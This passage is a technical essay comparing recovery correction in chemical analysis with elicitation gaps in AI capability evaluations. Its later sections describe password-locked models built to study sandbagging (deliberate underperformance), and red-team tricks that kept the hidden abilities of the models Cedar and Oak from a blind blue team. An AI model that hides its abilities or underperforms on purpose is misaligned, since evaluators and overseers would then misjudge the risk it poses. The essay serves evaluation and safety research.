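The choice can also determine whether a method is precise enough. With the mean arsenic recovery of 0.917 from the 22 sediments, a reading of 16.0 mg/kg becomes 17.4 ± 2.8 mg/kg if the laboratory corrects it, or 16.0 ± 2.9 mg/kg if the laboratory leaves it uncorrected and includes the spread of the recoveries in the uncertainty. The mean-squared-error formula for several materials would give 16.0 ± 3.8 mg/kg, just above the permitted uncertainty of 3.75 mg/kg. With correction, the laboratory can stay within that limit for readings up to 21.5 mg/kg.

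The first two options have similar uncertainties but can put the same sediment in different contamination classes. An uncorrected reading of 19.0 mg/kg falls in the cleanest class, which ends at 20 mg/kg. The corrected value is 20.7 mg/kg, which falls in the next class.

### When the scatter matters more than the bias

For a small bias, the choice of formula may hardly matter. Bettencourt da Silva works through three evaluations of a method for measuring nitrate in drinking water. The European limit is 50 mg/L, and the expanded uncertainty at that concentration must not exceed 7.5 mg/L.

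In the first evaluation, the laboratory spiked twenty waters without detectable nitrate to 0.400 mg/L and analysed them on twenty days. The mean was 0.389 mg/L, so the recovery was 0.972, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0285. The recovery was less than one standard uncertainty from 1, and the laboratory did not correct its results for recovery. For a sample containing 50 mg/L nitrate, which the laboratory had to dilute a hundredfold, it obtained an expanded uncertainty of 9.3 mg/L.

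Omitting u_R would reduce this to 8.8 mg/L, and adding the apparent loss of 2.8% as a squared bias would raise it to 9.7 mg/L. None of these values meets the requirement. The scatter of 8.4% accounts for 83% of the squared uncertainty, so treating the bias differently cannot help much.

The second evaluation adds twenty waters spiked to 0.200 mg/L and repeated analyses of two natural waters. The mean recovery of the two spiked sets is 0.996, with a standard uncertainty of 0.022. Pooling the standard deviations gives a scatter of 7.7% and an expanded uncertainty of 8.5 mg/L. The third evaluation uses the same data but fits a straight line to the scatter against concentration. At the concentration of the diluted sample, the line gives a scatter of 5.9%. This reduces the expanded uncertainty to 6.9 mg/L, which meets the requirement.

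Bettencourt da Silva considers all three evaluations valid, as long as the laboratory keeps checking them with other reference materials. Here the choice of model for the scatter changes the uncertainty by 2.4 mg/L, while the treatment of the bias changes it by less than 1 mg/L. In the orange example, the bias is 30% and the scatter is at most 4%, so the treatment of the bias determines nearly all of the uncertainty.

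### Why many laboratories still do not correct

Correcting a result for bias does not always improve it. Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a 2017 leaflet, recommends leaving a negligible bias alone and otherwise trying first to remove its cause. In the nitrate method, for example, the instrument measures the water directly, so a significant deviation would probably come from a poorly fitted calibration curve. The error would then vary with concentration, so a single recovery factor would not correct it, and the laboratory should fix the curve instead.

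If the laboratory cannot remove the cause, and the rules let it choose whether to correct, Eurachem sets further conditions. The laboratory must know the size of the bias reliably, the correction must suit all samples within the scope of the method, and the uncertainty of the correction must be smaller than the uncertainty from leaving the bias in. In the first example, correction is worthwhile because its uncertainty is 3.3% and the bias is 10%. Correcting a loss of 3% with the same u_R would gain nothing. Eurachem does not generally recommend correction when the cause is unknown. This is sensible if the laboratory has tested only one material, since it cannot tell whether its samples have the same bias. The objection is weaker for the arsenic method, which gave low results for 21 of 22 sediments.

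Some regulators accept a range of recoveries instead of requiring correction. The European Union, for example, accepts 70% to 120% for pesticides. The 2021 guidance that Bettencourt da Silva cites also allows a single recovery test to give between 60% and 140%. Accepting a range lets laboratories choose a method that suits their resources.

A laboratory can also base its uncertainty on the permitted range of recoveries. If every recovery in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is Δ/(2√3), where Δ is the width of the range. For the pesticide range this is 50% / 3.46 = 14.4%. Bettencourt da Silva notes that this may be too small, because the range is centred on 95% and a method at its lower end loses 30%. A cautious laboratory can instead use the largest permitted deviation, which gives 30% / √3 = 17.3%.

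With these values, the first example would become 100 ± 31 or 100 ± 36 µg/kg. Both uncertainties are much larger than those in the table because the calculation uses the permitted range of recoveries instead of the laboratory's measured recovery of 0.90. This makes sense for a statement about any laboratory that meets the rules, but it wastes information if the laboratory has measured its own recovery well.

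Legal limits can be another reason not to correct. Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1.0 mg/kg because properly treated crops gave results just below that value with a method that recovered 70%. Those crops really contained up to 1.4 mg/kg. If a laboratory corrects its results, it will reject crops that the regulator meant to allow. Thompson and colleagues accept this as a reason for reporting uncorrected results. The remedy would be to revise the limit and the reporting rule together.

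AOAC International refused to endorse correction as a general policy, and there were other objections. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, received a recommendation to adopt the IUPAC guidelines without the two sentences that call for correction and list the exceptions. The amended text appears in FAO's *Harmonized IUPAC Guidelines for the Use of Recovery Information on Analytical Measurement*.

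The rest of that recommendation requires a laboratory to state whether it has corrected a result and, if so, by how much and how it obtained the correction. For uncorrected results, Eurachem lists reporting the recovery and its uncertainty separately as an option. A customer who receives the result of 100 µg/kg with its 4% uncertainty, a recovery of 0.90 and a u_R of 0.03 can calculate the corrected value of 111 ± 12 µg/kg.

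## Gains found later in the same AI model

A laboratory can report a recovery alongside its result because it has measured a material whose content it knows. An AI evaluator who finds that a model solves 30% of a set of tasks has no such material. No organisation certifies a model's true success rate as, say, 40 ± 3%, and nobody knows the true value unless someone has deliberately planted an ability in the model. The evaluator can instead test the same model again later with better methods and see how far the score rises.

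### What the true value would be

If the 30% is defined as the success rate with a particular scaffold and a budget of, say, one million tokens per task, it is an operationally defined result and has no elicitation gap. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure how much computing a test allows. If another scaffold gives 45%, the second test measured something else. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise want evaluators to treat the budget, the feedback and the rules for submitting answers as part of the definition of the measurement.

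A score of this kind can still be wrong if something breaks during the test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. SecEval allows the model five tokens for its answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The scoring program then searched the error messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the accuracy was 81.4%. The model answered no questions in the first test, much like a chemical sample that never reached the instrument, so the rise of 81 points is not an elicitation gap.

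An elicitation gap exists only for a broader measurand, such as "what a capable user could get from this model", which is too vague to measure. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. The true value for the same model would therefore be different for a student with a chat window than for a government agency with a large budget.

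The date matters too, because methods improve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a red team (a group that plays the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists it stands in for. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the team can use it too, so it keeps its lead. But no developer can hire a team that stands in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods next year may be much better than anyone's today.

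A usable definition might be "the share of these tasks that five experienced engineers could get this model to solve by the end of 2026, with a month's preparation and $100 per attempt". The quantity defined this way still has no certified value. If engineers who meet the description reach 45%, the true value is at least about 45%, allowing for the test's random error. The result does not show how much higher the true value might be, just as repeated extractions do not show how much firmly bound analyte remains in a sample.

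Within that limit, the later test can serve as a reference method. If the earlier test gave 30% and the later one 45%, the recovery is 30/45 = 0.67 and the shortfall is 33% of the later score. The comparison is fair only if both tests use the same tasks and the same model weights (the numbers set by training).

### METR's measurement of 2024

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early measurement of this kind in March 2024. It used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, now long out of date. The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, repairing servers, simple hacking and answering hard questions using the web. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Success rates had levelled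 off by that limit.

METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The simplest gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python programs. The next used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. With the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and the agent took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained this second model, called a reward model, on 8,947 human ratings.

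| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's further training | Simplest | 5 ± 2% |
| June 2023 release | Simplest | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 release | All tools and reward model | 38 ± 6% |

METR calculated the 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from the 195 and recalculating the success rate.

OpenAI's further training raised the success rate by 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. But this training changed the weights, so only the last two rows compare the same model. They give a recovery of 30/38 = 0.79, or a shortfall of 21%. The difference between them is 8 points, with an uncertainty of ±8.5 points if the two errors were independent. METR, which ran both agents on the same tasks, also found that the difference was not statistically significant.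 The data are therefore compatible with a shortfall anywhere from almost nothing to about 40%.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's capability dramatically once the developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It noted that it may have overstated the gains, because it kept some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed on part of them, which favours tasks where agents of this strength differ. It may also have understated them, because it had no direct access to the weights and left many obvious techniques untried. Dangerous tasks may also be further from what OpenAI had trained for, which would leave more room for easy gains.

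A scaffold can also lower a score. Two ready-made agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who had picked one of them would have underestimated the model's ability by more, without knowing it.

In METR's study, the 26 points gained from OpenAI's training were comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and the 8 points from METR's scaffolding were much smaller than that step. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, overstates these results by reporting that METR found differences from elicitation "much larger than differences across model versions".

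### Gains expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) came out a few months before METR's report and collected gains from published papers. The methods ranged from prompts and tools to fine-tuning, a short period of additional training. Because the papers used different benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule), Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the computing used for the original training to get the same improvement.

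One example in the review is AlphaCode, a model that writes programs. A small version with several improvements to fine-tuning and to how it chose answers solved 7.5% of the problems. A larger version without them solved 6.7%, although training it had taken about six times as much computing. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore more than 6. Most of the methods in the review had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computing as the original training.

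Converting a gain of this kind into a shortfall in score requires knowing how the score rises with training. In one of the mathematics examples, 200 times as much computing raised the score from 52% to 72%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of computing, a fivefold gain corresponds to 6 points on that benchmark and a twentyfold gain to 11 points. On a benchmark where more training hardly helps, even a small improvement in score looks like an enormous gain. For one combination of methods, the same kind of calculation gives a factor of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

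Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so their review also depends on what other researchers chose to publish. They warn that the inventors of a method may pick benchmarks that favor it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. An evaluator also can't multiply the gains of several methods, because Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns. Their review is good evidence that cheap improvements are common, but it doesn't provide a recovery value that an evaluator could divide a result by.

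### Larger budgets for unchanged models

In 2026, the clearest gains in unchanged models came from letting them work for longer. AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

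When a model's score rises steadily with each doubling of tokens, no score in the tested range is the model's maximum. In an illustration from AISI, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the model should solve about 35% with 100 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues extended the comparison to other subjects. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, all with the same simple scaffold. When a model's working memory filled up, it replaced the earlier part of its work with a summary and continued. It could also submit a new answer after each attempt. The table shows how much the six models gained on average when the budget rose from the typical level in published evaluations (or the top of its range) to the larger one in the study. The last column divides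 this gain by the score at the larger budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Score at larger budget | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.67 ± 10.99 | 62.5% | 19% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.87 ± 10.40 | 41.7% | 28% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.26 ± 0.99 | 65.7% | 2% |
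| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 67.3% | 0.4% |

On HealthBench, a fifth benchmark with medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens gained only 0.3 points.

The gap depends on where the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget went from 1 to 10 million tokens. The table shows about 1 point or less for the same benchmarks because its typical budgets are already 7.3 and 16 million tokens. An elicitation gap is a difference between two procedures, so a figure for a model's gap means little unless both procedures are stated.

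McFadyen and colleagues took both scores from the same runs. They let each run continue to the larger budget, recorded when the model first reached its best answer, and counted only the successes before the smaller limit to get the smaller-budget score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, considers such paired comparisons the most credible kind, and they do remove chance differences between runs. However, a gain calculated this way can never be negative, even if longer work sometimes spoils a good answer. The smaller-budget score may also be lower than a real test at that budget would have given, because an agent that knew it had only a million tokens might have worked faster than one with ten million.

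The larger-budget score also depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. In half of the runs, the models were told after each submission whether it was right. With this feedback, the larger budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 without it. Someone who wants working software can often provide such feedback by running tests, but someone asking a question they cannot answer themselves usually can't. Even without feedback, a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. For a user who cannot pick out the right answer, the published score may therefore be higher than the true value instead of a lower bound on it.

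Other studies found cases in which a larger budget hardly helped. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget brought one model a negligible improvement on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, even though the model had regularly used up its tokens, which suggested that the limit was holding it back. The model may have been wasting its tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that success on Cybench rose with the budget for the models tested, though far from uniformly. On a benchmark of defensive security work, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement.

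Newer models tend to gain more. AISI measures progress in hacking by the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. A shortfall measured on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's, just as a recovery measured on powdered orange can be wrong for fresh fruit.

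### What published evaluations disclose

Published papers could supply many earlier scores for comparison if their authors stated how they tested the model, but they seldom do. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers evaluating language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and could analyse the full text of about a quarter of them. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21% of the full-text papers on such models reported whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any, and only 1.2% of papers reported every setting that applied.

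The omission extends beyond academic papers. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, including developers' announcements and leaderboards, and found no token budget in 42 of them. Readers cannot apply the 19% loss on FrontierMath at a budget of a million tokens to a score whose budget is unknown.

The audit's main result is that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on this index. Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume the test date for most papers. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median lag was 3.5 points. Both medians compare different models, so they do not show how much better the older model could have done.

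Gringras and Salahshoor also give an illustration for SWE-Bench Verified, another software benchmark, in which nine successive downgrades take the score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also replaces the model with an older one, so the 88% relative drop is not a measure of the elicitation gap. They say they cannot tell from their audit whether a better test would have changed any paper's conclusion.

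### A pooled estimate

To allow for a shortfall in the next model's score, an evaluator needs the shortfalls of several earlier models, measured on the same tasks with the same two procedures. McFadyen and colleagues report their gains as averages over six models, so this example uses invented shortfalls of 20%, 35% and 10% of the later score for three models.

The mean shortfall is 21.7%, and the root mean square is 24%. A laboratory that followed Nordtest would include the 24% in a symmetric uncertainty. All three models did better in the later test, so the evaluator learns more from the mean and a separate uncertainty for how far the next model may differ from it.

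The standard deviation between the three models is 12.6 points. The next model will differ from the mean for this reason, and the mean of three values is itself uncertain by 12.6/√3 = 7.3 points. Together these give

u_next = s × √(1 + 1/N) = 12.6 × √(1 + 1/3) = 14.5 points

Here s is the standard deviation between models and N is the number of models. To find an upper bound that the next shortfall should exceed only one time in twenty, the evaluator multiplies u_next by a factor from Student's t distribution. A standard deviation from three values has two degrees of freedom, which gives a factor of 2.92, so the bound is 21.7 + 2.92 × 14.5 = 64%.

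If the next model scores 30%, the best estimate of the score a later test would find is 30/0.783 = 38%, and the upper bound is 30/0.359 = 84%. Much of the gap between the two comes from having so few models. Ten models with the same mean and standard deviation would give upper bounds of 46% for the shortfall and 55% for the score.

The bound also assumes that shortfalls follow a normal distribution, which cannot be quite right. The same calculation gives a lower bound of −21%, which would mean that the later score was lower than the earlier one, but an evaluator would keep the better of the two. Using the logarithms of the recoveries (0.80, 0.65 and 0.90) instead gives an upper bound of 55% for the shortfall and 67% for the score. Three values are too few to show which calculation is better.

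Part of the spread may come from random error rather than real differences between models, because each shortfall is calculated from two scores that both have random errors. For METR's pair, treating the errors as independent gives the shortfall a standard uncertainty of about 10 points, nearly as large as the whole spread in this example. As with proficiency test results, the evaluator would then be counting random error as variation in the bias. Testing each model on more tasks would reduce the random error, but finding out how much shortfalls really vary requires testing more models.

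The published averages allow a similar calculation with real data if the figure after ± is the standard deviation between the six models. It cannot be the standard error of the mean, because for SWE-Bench Pro it is larger than the mean gain, and a standard error cannot exceed the mean when no model has a negative gain. With six models, the factor from Student's t distribution is 2.02. The upper bound on the next model's gain is 11.67 + 2.02 × 10.99 × √(1 + 1/6) = 36 points for FrontierMath and 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro.

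A laboratory with such different recoveries for two kinds of sediment would keep the results separate, and an evaluator should do the same with benchmarks. An average across the two benchmarks would be far too small for mathematics and far too large for software repair. Even the figure of 36 points covers only a tenfold increase in budget with one scaffold, and it is based on twelve mathematics problems. If newer models continue to gain more than older ones, this figure will be too low.

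Dividing by a recovery also fails when the score is close to zero. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. A test with 10 million tokens would have given a success rate of zero, which stays zero when divided by any recovery. The loss is then closer to a fixed amount than to a proportion, as when analyte binds to glassware. For long tasks, an evaluator would do better to plot success against token budget and check whether the curve is still rising.

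### Errors in the later score

The later test may also fall well short of what the model can do. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on AISI's hacking tasks, all ten were still improving at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. If every later test uses a similar scaffold, they may all have the same shortfall. An open competition would at least bring in a wider range of methods.

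Selective publication pushes the estimate the other way, because large gains are more likely to be published than failed attempts. Suppose the three invented models were the successes among five, and elicitation had gained nothing in the other two. The mean shortfall would be 13%, but the published results would give a mean of 21.7%. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones, which would correct this bias if other groups did the same and published them. Repaired faults can also be recorded as gains. Adding a single case like SecEval, with a shortfall of 99.6%, to the three invented values would raise their mean from 21.7% to 41%.

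A later score can be too high if the answers have leaked. McFadyen and colleagues used the public problems of FrontierMath and note that the newer models' training data may include them. If the model's weights are unchanged, such a leak affects both the earlier and the later test, so its effect may partly cancel in the difference between the scores. Other leaks affect only the later test. Someone may have posted a solution between the tests where an agent with web access can find it, or the scaffold's developer may have tuned the scaffold on the test tasks. METR avoided such tuning by leaving its 195 tasks out of all work on its agents.

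After further training, a later test may no longer concern the same model. GPT-4 went from 5% to 30% with training that only OpenAI could carry out at the time. The 30% is not a valid reference value if the measurand is what a customer could get from the first version through OpenAI's service, because the customer could not have done that training. It is relevant if the measurand is what a thief with a copy of the weights could get, since the thief could fine-tune the model. Even then, training can add new abilities as well as bring out existing ones, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Davidson and colleagues count fine-tuning among their enhancements, so their figures are better suited to estimating what a thief could get than what a customer could.

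### Safety margins for later improvement

A developer that restricts a model above a certain level of capability can allow for later gains by acting at a lower score. Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if a skilled user could get it to solve 50% of a set of hazardous tasks. Using the mean shortfall from the invented example, the developer would act at a measured score of 50% × 0.783 = 39%. It would act at 18% if it used the 95% bound of 64% on the shortfall, and at 22% if it used the bound from the logarithms.

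Food inspectors subtract the uncertainty to protect the producer. A safety margin instead protects the public, but it also restricts some models that would never have reached 50%.

Davidson and colleagues recommend such a buffer and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic called these numbers conservative but did not derive them from measured shortfalls. Such a rule protects against elicitation that makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do. It gives less protection if the model never succeeds within the test's budget but would with a larger one.

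An evaluator can replace part of the margin with a measurement. In AISI's March 2026 tests, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Five attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost around $5,000, a small sum compared with the consequences of restricting a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one. The margin would then only have to cover better scaffolds, further training and even larger budgets.

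The size of the margin also depends on how long it must last. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve, as Redwood Research suggests, and the margin needs to cover only the gains before the next test. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer who monitors how customers use the model can block a risky enhancement, which reduces the need for a margin. Once someone has stolen the weights, or the developer has published them, neither remedy is available. The margin would then have to cover the gains from every method found later, and the gains measured so far, mostly from larger budgets with a simple scaffold, don't set an upper limit on those.

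## AI models with a deliberately hidden ability

Researchers can test an elicitation method much as a chemist tests an extraction, by hiding a known ability in a model and measuring how much of it the method finds. They usually do this with a password lock. They train a model to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The score with the password is the unlocked score, and the score without it is the locked score. They then try to raise the locked score without using the password, and calculate

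recovered share = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems with the password and 20% without it, and elicitation raises the 20% to 50%. The recovered share is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. This is the difference formula for a spiked sample, with the score without the password in place of the native analyte and the 40-point gap in place of the amount added. A chemist knows the amount added to within about 1%, but researchers have to measure the gap with a test that has random error.

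### Locking and unlocking a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, locked models with about 7 billion weights, which are very small by the standards of 2026. They trained each model to imitate good answers when the prompt began and ended with the password, and to imitate a much weaker model's answers otherwise. Most training prompts without the correct password contained a wrong one, such as a line of chess moves, so that the model would learn to give good answers only for the correct password. The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and testing.

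Fine-tuning on good solutions brought the models close to their unlocked scores on three of the four tasks. For programming and mathematics, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. On the fourth task, explaining errors, scores stayed well below the unlocked level when the models were trained on reference explanations, but came close to it when they were trained on answers from the strong model they had learned to imitate.

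The quality of the examples limited how much of their hidden ability the locked models recovered. When the examples were solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their unlocked scores, however many examples they received. An evaluator less skilled than the model may have the same difficulty. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

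An evaluator who has no good solutions but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning instead. The model produces many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever found a correct solution, because training then had little to strengthen.

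### Tests on other models

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering as ways to draw out hidden abilities. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it works. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), fine-tuning was the recommended method, prompting also worked on multiple-choice questions but not on programming, and steering failed.

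Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using school science questions. Their own form of steering, called grafting, sets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. The table shows the recovered shares for four of the models, whose names end with their size in billions of weights. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three or four repetitions.

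| Locked model | Gap in points | Fine-tuning | Grafting | Random noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 102 ± 1% | 98 ± 3% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 90 ± 10% | 98 ± 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 92 ± 6% | 96 ± 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 100 ± 0% | 94 ± 5% | 0% |

Grafting also recovered 99% and 94% on two locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues published, but only 44% on a third. Steering therefore failed earlier at least partly because of the particular method used.

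A gap of 98 points means that the locked model got at most 2% of the questions right. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model must have been choosing wrong answers. If elicitation only made it guess at random, the score would rise to 25% and the recovered share would be at least 23%, although the model had shown no knowledge of science. Small recovered shares on such models are therefore weak evidence of recovered ability, but guessing can't explain shares near 100%.

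Fine-tuning did much worse in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), which retested locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. On one of them, showing the model five solved examples in the prompt gave 58% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 28% on average, with a spread of 17 points over five trials. The number of examples or the training settings could explain why fine-tuning worked for Le and colleagues but not here.

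### A recovered share and its uncertainty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores needed to calculate a recovered share for a larger model. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. In this exercise by AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, a red team locked two copies of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, with passwords and named them Cedar and Oak. Without their passwords, both imitated a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

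| Model and task | Locked | Unlocked | Original Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Cedar, programming | 44% | 48% | 48% |
| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 58% | 56% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 41% | 56% |

Fine-tuning Cedar on one solved science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, from 31% to 48%. The recovered share is 17/27 = 0.63.

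There were 78 hacking tasks. If the model attempted each one once, a score p has a standard uncertainty of about √(p(1 − p)/78), which is 5.2 points for the locked score L, 5.7 for the score after elicitation E and 5.6 for the unlocked score U. The formula for spiked samples would give the recovered share an uncertainty of 0.34. But that formula assumes that the amount added has an independent error, whereas here the locked score appears both above and below the line. If it is too low by chance, both the gain and the gap look too large, and the errors partly cancel. Allowing for this gives

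u_R = √(u_E² + (1 − R)²u_L² + R²u_U²) / (U − L)

The standard uncertainty of the recovered share R is √(5.7² + 0.37² × 5.2² + 0.63² × 5.6²) / 27 = 0.26, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.1. The training recovered some of the hidden ability, but the interval is too wide to show whether it recovered a small part or all of it. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the calculation treats the three scores as independent even though they come from the same tasks. Under the same assumptions, reducing the standard uncertainty to 0.10 would take about 500 tasks.

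A small gap increases the uncertainty, just as a small spike does. If the gap had been 4 points, as it was for Cedar's programming, the same random errors would have made the uncertainty almost seven times as large.

### Recovering more than was hidden

Oak gained about 35 points when Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned it on one solved hacking task. The gap between its locked and unlocked scores was 13 points, so the recovered share is 2.7. Its score after fine-tuning was 22 points above the unlocked score, nearly three times the standard uncertainty of that difference, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

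Oak's unlocked score evidently understated its ability. The original model solved 56% of the tasks and Oak with its password solved only 41%, so the training that created the lock may have damaged the model, or the password may have only partly opened the lock. Replacing the unlocked score with the original model's score gives a recovered share of 35/28 = 1.25, which is still above 1.

The solved example may also have improved Oak in ways unrelated to the lock. Similar training raised some scores by 10 points in models without a lock. In tic-tac-toe, it raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning game from the example.

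Chemists detect this kind of error with a blank. Here, the equivalent is to give the unlocked model the same training and use its new score in place of the old one. If the locked and unlocked models perform equally well after training, the method has recovered everything that was hidden. Without the unlocked model's new score, a recovered share near 1 could combine incomplete recovery with some new learning.

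### A blind search

In most of these experiments, the researchers know that the model has a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues also gave Cedar, Oak and three models without a lock to a blue team that did not know which ones had a lock. This resembles a proficiency test in which the laboratory is led to believe that the test sample came from a customer.

The red team made the search difficult. Early versions of Cedar improved a great deal when the prompt contained solved examples, so the red team included such prompts in Cedar's training. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives. Yew, one of the models without a lock, was a copy of the small Llama with 300 inactive layers added to make it look like a large model performing badly.

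The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three models without a lock and recommended only Cedar for release. After up to 80 more hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly. It now caught Cedar, but it cleared Oak because it had run out of time to train on the hacking tasks.

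Fine-tuning on one solved example from the task brought both locked models up to at least their unlocked scores wherever they had been underperforming. It was less useful for identifying the locked models, because the other models' scores sometimes rose too. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do does not need to identify them, since the higher score is the better estimate regardless of why the first score was lower.

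### Planted and natural abilities

A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one, just as a pesticide added to chopped fruit is easier to extract than one the fruit absorbed as it grew. Some planted abilities are very easy to recover. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), inserting a stored password into the model's context restored the whole ability in three models, and a wrong password worked as well as the right one. Greenblatt and colleagues found that on two of their four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised the score of the model hiding its ability.

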